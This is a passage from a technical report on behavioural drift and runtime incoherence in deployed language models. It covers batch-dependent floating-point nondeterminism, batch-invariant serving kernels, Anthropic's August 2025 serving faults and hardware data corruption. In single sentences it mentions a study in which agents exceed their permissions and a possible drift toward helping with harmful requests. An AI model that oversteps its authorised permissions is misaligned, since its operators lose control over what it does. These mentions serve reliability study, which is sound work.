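# Behavioural drift and runtime incoherence in deployed language models: causes, measurement and effect on fleet reliability

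## What drift and runtime incoherence mean

Behavioural drift is a change over time in a deployed language model's outputs for the same inputs and user-visible settings. Runtime incoherence is disagreement at a single time among outputs that ought to agree, whether from two repeats of one request, two machines running the same model or the steps of one task. Both terms describe the running service, which combines the numerical weights produced by training with instructions, settings, serving software and often many machines. Engineers can change any of these other parts while the model's name stays the same.

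Operators of online services usually monitor uptime, speed and error rates, none of which measures what a language model writes. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint (the address through which a user sends requests to a named model) can pass its health checks while its formatting, tone or use of tools shifts. For example, a shop might use a model to read customers' emails and return a short record for each in a fixed format, such as `{"action": "refund", "order": 4417}`. An ordinary program, a parser, then reads the record and starts the refund. If the model begins to put a polite sentence in front of the record, the parser rejects the reply because it expects a brace as the first character, and the refunds stop. Uptime still shows as 100 per cent because every request succeeds in the usual time,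 and the replies even contain the right decision.

### The path of a request

Before the customer's email reaches the model, a harness, the software around the model, combines it with a system prompt (the shop's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools the model may call, and perhaps passages from the shop's help pages. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* describes this layer as the scaffold through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and keeps track of its state. The shop can edit the prompt, and someone in another department can rewrite the help pages. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists both among the changes that can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to its code.

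The assembled text then goes to the provider. If several models share one address, a router selects the model. A load balancer then sends the request to a replica, which is one running copy of that model on one machine or group of chips. The router and load balancer are typically separate programs, according to *RouteBalance* (2026), a study of serving on mixed hardware, and the load balancer may simply send requests to each replica in turn. All the replicas of one nominal model make up its fleet. They may differ in chip type, software version or arithmetic precision, so a new routing rule can move a customer's requests from one kind of machine to another.

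On the replica, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the model handles as numbers. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) divides the rest of the computation into two stages. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and caches intermediate results for every token. During decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, reading the cached results instead of recomputing them. The replica processes many customers' requests together in a batch, adding one token to each per iteration, and requests continually join and leave. The make-up of the batch depends on traffic, which no single user can see or control. A provider can change the replica's tokenizer, its weights, the number of bits used to store each weight (reducing it, called quantization, saves memory), the inference engine that organises the work,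 and the kernels, which are the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip.

Each decoding step yields a list of logits, one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user or the harness sets. Suppose the reply can start with only two tokens, an opening brace with a logit of 2 or the word "Sure" with a logit of 1. The brace has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and 0.88 at 0.5. As T approaches zero, the brace's probability approaches 1, and serving software commonly handles a temperature of exactly zero by always taking the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, the software samples a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the next step. One different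 token changes the input to every later step, so two replies that differ at the third word may have little in common by the end. The provider also controls the default values for the temperature and the other sampling settings. The finished text goes back through the harness and, in the shop's case, on to the parser.

### A notation for both

Because replies are partly random, a change in behaviour means a change in the probability distribution over replies. This distribution, P(y | x, r, t), gives the probability of output y given input x, replica r and time t. The input x includes everything the user sends and every setting the user can see, so its contents depend on who the user is. For the shop, which writes the system prompt, the prompt is part of x. The customer sends only an email, so for the customer an edit to the system prompt is a cause of drift.

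Behavioural drift is a change along t. For the same x, P(y | x, r, t₁) differs from P(y | x, r, t₂). Users seldom know which replica answered them, however, and what they face is an average over the fleet:

P(y | x, t) = Σᵣ w(r, t) × P(y | x, r, t)

The weight w(r, t) is the share of requests that replica r handles at time t. If the weights change, an endpoint can drift even though no machine in the fleet has changed. For example, the polite sentence might open 1 per cent of replies on older chips and 20 per cent on newer ones. With a tenth of the traffic on the newer chips, the parser rejects 2.9 per cent of replies. If the provider raises that share to half, the parser rejects 10.5 per cent.

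In runtime incoherence, t is fixed. Between replicas, it is a difference between P(y | x, r₁, t) and P(y | x, r₂, t). Between repeats on one replica, it is spread within a single distribution when the task allows only one answer, or when a temperature of zero should have removed randomness. The steps of one run fit the notation less neatly because the text grows, so each step has a different x. Incoherence between steps is a contradiction between the claims or decisions made at each, as when an assistant finds an order eligible for a refund at its third step and ineligible at its ninth, with no new facts in between. Session drift is a change that develops as one conversation or run grows longer while the served system stays the same.

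*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) separated the effect of t from the variation between repeats by having chatbots score the same items in two runs a day over several weeks. The difference between two runs on the same day served as a noise floor, the difference that a measurement shows between two samples of an unchanged system. For every model, the difference between scores from consecutive days exceeded this floor, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the presidential actions. Scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points for four of the configurations, still less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated those configurations from other models on the same day. The scores therefore changed over time by more than the variation between repeats, but the chatbots could search the web, so the news may account for part of the change and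 the providers for the rest.

### Variety, error and improvement

Variation between replies to the same request can be intended. Someone who asks for a slogan five times at a temperature of 0.7 wants five different slogans. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran each of a set of prompts 20 or 30 times on two small models and divided the number of distinct replies by the total. At a temperature of 0.7 the share was 0.987 for both models, so nearly every reply was new. At zero it fell to 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves remotely, and to 0.09 for llama3.1-8b on a local machine. A model that never varied would have scored between 0.03 and 0.05, so both models still showed some variation that the setting was meant to remove and that needs explaining. The measure counts harmless paraphrases as distinct replies, so it overstates disagreement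 in meaning.

Which outputs should agree depends on the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of consistency from aviation and nuclear engineering, meaning the same behaviour across runs under identical conditions. It applies the idea to whether an agent succeeds, the path it takes and the resources it uses. The paper notes that a consistent path matters where an auditor must retrace the process, but may be unwelcome in open-ended creative work. For the shop, the refund decision and the format of the record must be the same on every repeat, but the wording of the apology can vary.

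Agreement is not evidence of correctness either. Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The score is 0 when half the attempts succeed, and 1 when they all succeed or all fail. An assistant that refuses every valid refund request, on every replica and in every month, shows neither drift nor incoherence. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* uses "epistemic drift" for a less obvious case, in which a model stays consistent with itself and passes its standard checks while its outputs gradually become less accurate.

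A system can improve and still have drifted. The update that put the polite sentence in front of the record could also have made the refund decisions more accurate. Customers would have benefited, but the parser would still have broken. Even where nothing breaks, Leshin and colleagues warn that earlier safety tests and guardrails may no longer apply after a silent change, because they were made for the system as it was before.

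### Data drift and concept drift

Machine learning used the word "drift" well before chatbots, for a different problem. An engineer trains a model on past examples, each with an input X and a correct label y, and then the world changes. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of the two, and split that distribution into factors:

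Pₜ(X, y) = Pₜ(X) × Pₜ(y | X)

The first factor describes which inputs arrive, and the second describes which answers are right for them. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for a change in either. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) reports that others call a change in the inputs "data drift" and keep "concept drift" for a change in the right answers. The second factor closely resembles P(y | x, r, t), but its y is the true label, while the y in P(y | x, r, t) is whatever the model wrote.

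If the emails to the support assistant shift in December from questions about sizes to complaints about late parcels, that is data drift. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 in January and the assistant still promises 30, that is concept drift, and the replies are wrong because the assistant's behaviour has not changed. Behavioural drift would mean that the assistant replied differently to the same email under the same policy.

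The difference affects how one looks for each. A shop cannot keep its customers' emails from changing, but it can repeatedly send the same test prompts to an endpoint, so any shift in the replies must come from something other than the prompts. Leshin and colleagues' monitoring system relies on this. According to Lu and colleagues, the largest family of older detection methods tracks a model's error rate. These methods need correct answers for comparison and would miss a change of format that left every decision correct.

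Some of the older mathematics of drift in data streams also applies to language models. Hinder and colleagues give a theorem that a data stream is free of drift exactly when the data and their arrival times are statistically independent. Applied to the replies to one fixed prompt, this means an endpoint has no behavioural drift exactly when a reply carries no information about when it came. Hinder and colleagues' categories for how drift unfolds over time also fit served models. A provider that swaps the weights overnight causes an abrupt change. In a staged rollout, a growing share of replicas runs the new version, so users receive replies from both versions in shifting proportions, which they would call gradual drift. A load that peaks every afternoon could cause recurring drift.

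### Competing definitions

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call the field's common terminology "nascent" in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop participant they quote used "interpretive drift" to mean people changing their own habits through using a system.

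The closest published concept to behavioural drift is the loss of what Leshin and colleagues call endpoint stability, the consistency of the distribution of responses under a fixed prompt set and fixed user-visible settings. The loss can have any cause, from new weights to a replacement chip. They concede that instability is not always easy to classify. If a provider continually routes requests to different kinds of machines, it adds constant randomness, which makes a change hard to distinguish from an endpoint that is "always somewhat unstable".

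*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) focuses more narrowly on disposition drift. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a particular way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and disposition drift is any change in such tendencies. The polite sentence that broke the shop's parser was a failure of endpoint stability, but the model's disposition did not change. Conversely, a model might become more willing to help with rare harmful requests while its replies to a set of everyday test prompts stayed the same.

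Nicholson uses "baseline behavioural drift" for the variability among repeats of one prompt, with no reference to time, and "behavioural drift" alone for progressive change over time or between versions. In the notation above, baseline drift is either ordinary sampling or runtime incoherence, depending on whether the repeats should have agreed. The two kinds of drift need different treatment, because averaging over more repeats reduces the scatter but does not restore an earlier distribution.

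In research on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, "drift" mostly refers to events within a single run. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses "agent drift" for the progressive degradation of agents over long interactions and reserves "behavioral drift" for the emergence of strategies that were absent at the start. All the figures in the paper come from simulation. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines drift more precisely, using the set of step sequences that would carry out the task faithfully. Drift begins at step d if the run matched one of these sequences up to that point but can follow none of them afterwards. Much of this is session drift, since the weights, machines and settings may all have stayed constant. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the word more broadly,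 to agents that exceed their permissions. Among tasks where this happened at least once in four attempts, it happened in about 83 to 86 per cent of attempts, so it is closer to a stable fault than to a change.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), by contrast, uses "model drift failures" to cover silent updates by a provider, shifts in what users send, and the decline in quality that comes with very long prompts. An operator who sees only that label does not know whether to question the provider, test the model on the new inputs or shorten the prompts.

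"Runtime incoherence" has no settled technical definition. The closest wording in print is "runtime control coherence", which *SORT-AI* (2026), a conceptual preprint, uses for agreement among the schedulers and other control programs that run large computing jobs. A system could lack that kind of coherence and still give two replies that match perfectly. "Incoherence" alone has nearly opposite senses. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of a model's error that comes from variance between repeated attempts, a quantity better called error-incoherence. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of probability judgments, reserves the word for contradictions that persist under every rewording of a question, and calls variation with wording "instability". This report therefore stipulates that runtime incoherence means disagreement at one time among outputs that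 should agree, whatever the cause and whether or not any of the outputs is right.

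## Why identical requests get different answers

Two identical requests to one model often produce different text, even at a temperature of zero, which should make the text identical. The main cause is rounding, which changes the tokens' scores slightly depending on how many other requests the machine is handling. Sometimes the change is enough to put a different token first.

### From other people's traffic to a different word

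Language models compute in floating point, a number format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Many run in bf16, a 16-bit format that stores only 7 binary digits after the first, and the chip rounds any result that needs more. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with their size, from 0.0078 just above 1 to 0.0625 between 8 and 16.

Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change their total. For example, adding 1, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003 from left to right gives 1, because the result rounds back to 1 after each addition. If the numbers are added in pairs, the first pair rounds to 1 and the second makes 0.006. Together they make 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes such discrepancies smaller but does not remove them.

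*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two orders of addition to show how batch size can affect a total. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for this work, contains many cores that calculate in parallel. If a kernel has one row of four numbers to add and two cores to do it, it gives each core a pair and then adds the two partial sums. If it has four rows, each core can take whole rows and add them from left to right. The total for the first row may therefore differ between the two cases, even though its numbers are the same. Matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation all contain long sums of this kind, and the number of rows depends on how many requests share the batch, which varies with traffic.

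Traffic can also affect answers less directly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the batch can determine how many pieces an attention kernel splits its work into and how several GPUs combine their partial results. A model also groups its sums differently when it reads 100 tokens as a prompt (prefill) and then generates 50 (decode) than when it reads all 150 at once. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, other requests can have a larger effect than rounding. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking a provider's computations, notes that the sub-networks a token uses can depend on what else the machine is processing.

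In the shop example, a tiny numerical discrepancy can change the output. Suppose exact arithmetic would give the opening brace a logit of 12.50 and the word "Sure" a logit of 12.53, and the replica stores its final scores in bf16. The nearest available values are 12.5 and 12.5625, with the halfway point at 12.53125, so both scores round to 12.5 and the tokens tie. The sampler in SGLang, a widely used serving engine, breaks ties by returning whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42*. If that is the brace, the parser receives its record. On a busier afternoon, the additions run in another order and the score for "Sure" comes out as 12.532, which rounds up to 12.5625. The sampler then picks "Sure" and the refund stops. Exact arithmetic would have chosen "Sure" both times, so the parser got its record the first time only because of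 rounding. Prompts this close to a tie are also useful for testing whether an endpoint has changed.

Once two replies to the same request differ by a token, the model is continuing a different text in each. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then under a load of six requests a second, and compared the two 512-token replies to each request. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some replies matched to the end. Most pairs that did differ diverged almost immediately after the first differing token.

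### Why thread timing is rarely the cause

Engineers have often given another explanation, that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition changes from run to run. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab accepts that this can happen but rejects it as the usual cause. Its simplest evidence is that a GPU multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times returns the same result to the last bit, even though that calculation also uses concurrent threads and floating-point numbers.

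Timing affects the result only where a kernel uses an atomic add, which lets cores update a shared total in whatever order they finish. The forward pass, the computation from prompt to logits, typically contains none. A batch usually has enough separate rows to keep every core busy, and a kernel that does split a sum can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of AI-written GPU kernels, is slightly more cautious and calls such additions "uncommon" in the forward pass. vLLM, another widely used engine, has at least one exception. According to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*, its deterministic mode replaces atomic additions in a routine for LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model.

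Changing the batch size can change a model's numerical results in a reproducible way. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, once alone and once together with the rest of the 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, but each was the same on every repeat. A server is therefore deterministic given all the requests it receives, but its variation can seem random to a customer who sees only their own request. An engineer who repeats a request on an idle test machine may get the same reply every time and wrongly conclude that the live service is stable.

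The company then tested a whole model by sending Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It received 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in 8, both of which are correct. The 992 must have split again at many later points, since no version appeared more than 78 times. When the company switched to kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. The weights, prompt and temperature had stayed the same, so this is direct evidence for the batch explanation, though for only one prompt and one model.

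### How much the answers change

A model can word its answer differently and still reach the same decision. Xin and colleagues gave two models the 1,319 school-level maths problems in the GSM8K test set at three levels of server load. Load changed the text of 790 solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 by Llama-3.1-70B, but it changed the final answer to only 33 and 16 problems, respectively. Accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points because the newly correct and newly incorrect answers nearly cancelled out. If load affected the shop's refund decisions in the same way, average accuracy would barely change, but one or two customers in a hundred would receive a decision that depended on how busy the server was.

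Rounding differences are more likely to change the answer when a model reasons at greater length. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at a temperature of zero under 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated this in the number formats bf16, fp16 (10 bits for the digits) and fp32 (23 bits). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

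| Model | AIME'24, bf16 | AIME'24, fp16 | AIME'24, fp32 | MATH500, bf16 | MATH500, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest deviation, 9.15 points, was on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so it amounts to a little under three problems. The spread is far smaller on the 500 problems of MATH500. The text varied much more than the scores. More than 90 per cent of the first model's MATH500 replies diverged somewhere across the configurations in bf16, against 2.2 per cent in fp32. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to thread scheduling, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects, but their measurements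 are valid whichever explanation is right. However, the measurements don't separate the effect of batch size from that of different hardware.

One of their examples closely matches the arithmetic of the shop's tie. At the point where two replies diverged, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while the other gave them 46.64 and 46.65 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their softmax probabilities. That difference is 0.125 for the first pair and almost zero for the second. In bf16, adjacent values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the two logits were probably one step apart in the first configuration and equal in the second.

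At higher precision, results still depend on the order of operations, but the errors are so small that few near-ties can flip. A compiler fault that silently lowers precision makes the errors larger, so more near-ties can flip. Yuan and colleagues estimate that full fp32 doubles memory use and running time compared with bf16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each to 32 bits just before use. It needed 34 per cent less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of replies diverged.

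Outsiders can observe the variation at commercial endpoints but not its cause. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports 50 runs at a temperature of zero for each of three versions of a coding task. A model on a local machine produced one or two distinct files per version, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 6 to 21, and Mistral Medium produced 42 to 50. The files differed in variable names, spacing and comments. Haiku had produced identical output every time in the study's earlier tests, which used other prompts, so stable output on one prompt is weak evidence of stability on another.

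Users can no longer set the temperature to zero on many newer hosted models. *Wrong and More Confident*, a 2026 experiment in which models sat a graduate economics exam, found that OpenAI's own service returns an error if a request to a reasoning model sets the temperature. The same request succeeded through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, so a user there could easily believe the setting had worked. Losing this control may not matter much for consistency. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compared nine hosted models that offer no temperature control with claude-sonnet-4.6 at zero, and the Claude model's answers matched each other no more often than the other models' answers did.

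Nicholson's comparison of a hosted and a local model shows how hard it is to tell what causes such variation. The prompts fell into five categories, from loose requests for advice to translations under strict rules. At a temperature of zero, repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times produced about five to seven distinct replies from the hosted model, gpt-4o-mini, and two or three from the local one, llama3.1-8b. Substituting synonyms in the prompt more than doubled the share of distinct replies, to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.27 for llama3.1-8b.

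Other customers' traffic could explain the figure for gpt-4o-mini, but not the one for llama3.1-8b, which Nicholson ran on a single GPU with a batch size of 1 and fixed seeds. One possible cause is caching. If the engine processed the whole prompt on the first run and reused stored results on later ones, it would have grouped its sums differently, but Nicholson did not test this. The two models differ in both design and hosting, so it is impossible to tell which accounts for the gap between them. The study used only short, single-turn prompts.

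### A test that found no flips

One experiment appears to contradict all this. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied 512 random numbers by a random matrix to obtain 1,024 outputs, and treated these as logits. The GPU did this once for the single input and once for the same input in a batch of 16. Over 10,000 trials the outputs differed slightly, but the highest-scoring one never changed. If the errors had been independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability of a flip would have been

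P(flip) = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Δ is the gap between the top two scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the measured σ of 0.00117 in bf16, the formula predicts flips in 1.36 per cent of trials, or 136 in all.

Yashwanth attributes the gap between prediction and result to correlated errors. If the top two scores move together, their order stays the same. Exact ties may also contribute. The formula gives a tied pair an even chance of flipping, but software that always returns the first of two equal values picks the same one every time, provided the stored values do not change.

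Multiplying two random matrices once is also a milder test than running a full model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with several multiplications and nonlinear steps between them, and errors in one layer carry into the next. The cache then stores these errors, so they enter the computation of every later token. Language also produces near-ties whenever two phrasings are about equally natural, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City", while there is no particular reason to expect them from random matrices.

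Even taken at face value, zero flips in 10,000 trials does not rule out many divergent replies. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If each token of a 1,000-token reply carried that risk independently, 26 per cent of replies would contain at least one flip (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰). Yashwanth's measurements give good reason to doubt the simple noise formula, but the experiments on whole models show that flips do occur.

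### Batch-invariant serving and its cost

The remedy that Thinking Machines Lab tested is batch invariance. In Zhao and colleagues' definition, a kernel F has this property if a request gets the same output in any batch and at any position in it:

xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

Here X and X′ are batches of n and m requests, and the same request is at position i in X and position j in X′. Three operations in the model involve long sums, so they needed new kernels.

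- Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token by their root mean square. The batch-invariant version adds up each token's squares on one core, even when the batch is so small that other cores stand idle.
- Matrix multiplication normally switches between methods as the batch grows, and may split each sum among cores when the batch is small. The new kernel uses one configuration for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab put the loss of speed at about 20 per cent compared with Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a 63 per cent loss for the same kernels on one of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices.
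- Attention is the hardest case. During decode, each new token requires a sum over all the earlier ones, and splitting this sum is often the only way to occupy the chip. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four parts of 250, with the number of parts depending on how busy the chip is. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts instead, at 256, 256, 256 and 232, so the boundaries never move.

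In the company's speed test, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with vLLM's ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the new ones. An improvement to attention cut the slower time to 42 seconds. Within weeks, SGLang's developers had built a deterministic mode on the same kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that this mode was 34 per cent slower on average and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

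Later measurements on larger models and busier servers showed greater slowdowns. With Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found in November 2026 that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The highest ratios came from servers so overloaded that their queues kept growing. The slowdown also affects customers who don't need repeatability. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven ordinary requests on SGLang, it produced a total of 931 tokens a second, but when they made one of them deterministic, the total fell to 415.

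Several newer designs keep the fast kernels and make output repeatable by other means. Gond and colleagues' system generates text at full speed, then recomputes blocks of tokens in a fixed shape and discards any that do not match. It runs this check only for requests that need it, and in the same eleven-request test it produced 911 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and pad every decode batch to one size. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch, and added 5.4 to 6.9 per cent to vLLM's running time with batches of four. Detent, by Xin and colleagues, fixes in advance the few values through which traffic affects the choice of kernel. It took 4 to 17 per cent longer per token than the standard engines, but its speed depends on being tuned for the right traffic. On one model, settings tuned for short chats took up to 4.2 times as long on lengthy documents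 as settings tuned for those documents.

Neither vLLM nor SGLang is deterministic by default. vLLM still labels its deterministic mode a beta feature, and operators have to turn on SGLang's, according to its *Deterministic Inference* documentation. Both modes also cover temperatures above zero, so a request repeated with the same seed (the number that starts the random draws) should get the same reply. According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels to make attention batch-invariant in its V4 model.

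Modes meant to make results repeatable do not work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of logits while varying the batch, how the prompt was divided, the boundary between prefill and decode, and whether cached text was used. With vLLM's mode on, the logits for Llama-3.1-8B matched in every comparison. For Gemma3-4B, both engines' modes produced mismatches in all four categories, and with one of vLLM's two attention kernels, the logits matched in only 193 of 296 batch comparisons. vLLM does not list Gemma 3 among its tested models. A mismatch in the logits often leaves the chosen token unchanged, but the operator can no longer rely on getting identical text.

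All these guarantees hold for one configuration at a time. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs that share a model, because each can alter the arithmetic. Two replicas on different chips can therefore give different answers to the same request, even if each always repeats its own answer.

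## Faults and differences among machines and hosting companies

A provider that runs one model on several kinds of chip gains capacity, but it has to maintain separate kernels, compilers and settings for each kind. A mistake in one of these can change the answers from part of the fleet while the rest behaves normally. When separate companies host the same published weights, each also chooses its own number format, prompt format and limits, so more can differ.

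### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time. The company served Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers could reach it directly or through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which are cloud services.

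On August 5, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. This affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and the early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A shift in the traffic weights w(r, t) was enough to cause this increase.

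About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered one message was likely to receive the follow-ups too, so one programmer could get poor answers for hours while a colleague noticed nothing. On the cloud services, the share of messages misrouted peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI.

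On August 25, Anthropic caused another fault by deploying a wrong configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A reply to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

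### How the most probable token disappeared

The remaining fault was in the code that chooses each token. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The software finds these tokens with an operation called top-k, which returns the k most probable ones. The model is spread over tens of chips or more, so the chips must exchange data to agree on a ranking, and an exact ranking used to be slow. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

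A mismatch in precision had already caused errors here. The model computed its probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32. By default, XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs, may convert some operations to fp32 to save time. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable ran at different precisions and sometimes produced different results, which dropped that token from the list of candidates.

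A simplified version of the shop's example shows how this can happen. Suppose the opening brace has a probability of 0.7311, which bf16 stores as 0.7305. At a temperature of zero, one operation finds the highest probability in fp32, and another keeps only the tokens whose stored probability is at least that high. Because 0.7305 is lower than 0.7311, the software discards the brace, even though it is by far the most probable token.

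Anthropic's engineers noticed in December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes went missing at a temperature of zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to mixed-precision arithmetic, rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. The new code went live on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates).

However, the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The outcome also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so trying to observe the fault could make it disappear. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs).

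Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported matching symptoms, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there. It then switched to an exact top-k, which had become much more efficient to run, and moved some further operations to fp32. This repair also changed behaviour slightly by altering which tokens fall just inside the top-p threshold, and Anthropic advised that in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

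### Why the tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers test the system by hand and deploys to a small "canary" group first. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray foreign word may not make the final answer wrong. Their scores were also noisy. A fault in 0.8 per cent of requests can lower a score by at most 0.8 percentage points, and many benchmarks vary by more than that between runs. An evaluation that bypasses the live router cannot detect a routing fault.

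Users' complaints were hard to interpret because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service and to develop better tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

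### Chips that return wrong values

Anthropic's faults were all in software or its settings, so engineers could remove them by reversing a change. A defective chip can also alter a model's output on one machine, even when all the software is correct. If the hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error, the fault is called silent data corruption.

Hardware errors can come from a manufacturing defect, wear or, less often, a particle of radiation that flips a bit. Some defects appear only with particular data or at a particular voltage or temperature, and some only after months of use. Memory usually has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware repair one wrong bit and detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that these codes do not cover mistakes made during a calculation.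 Three or more flipped bits in memory can also escape them.

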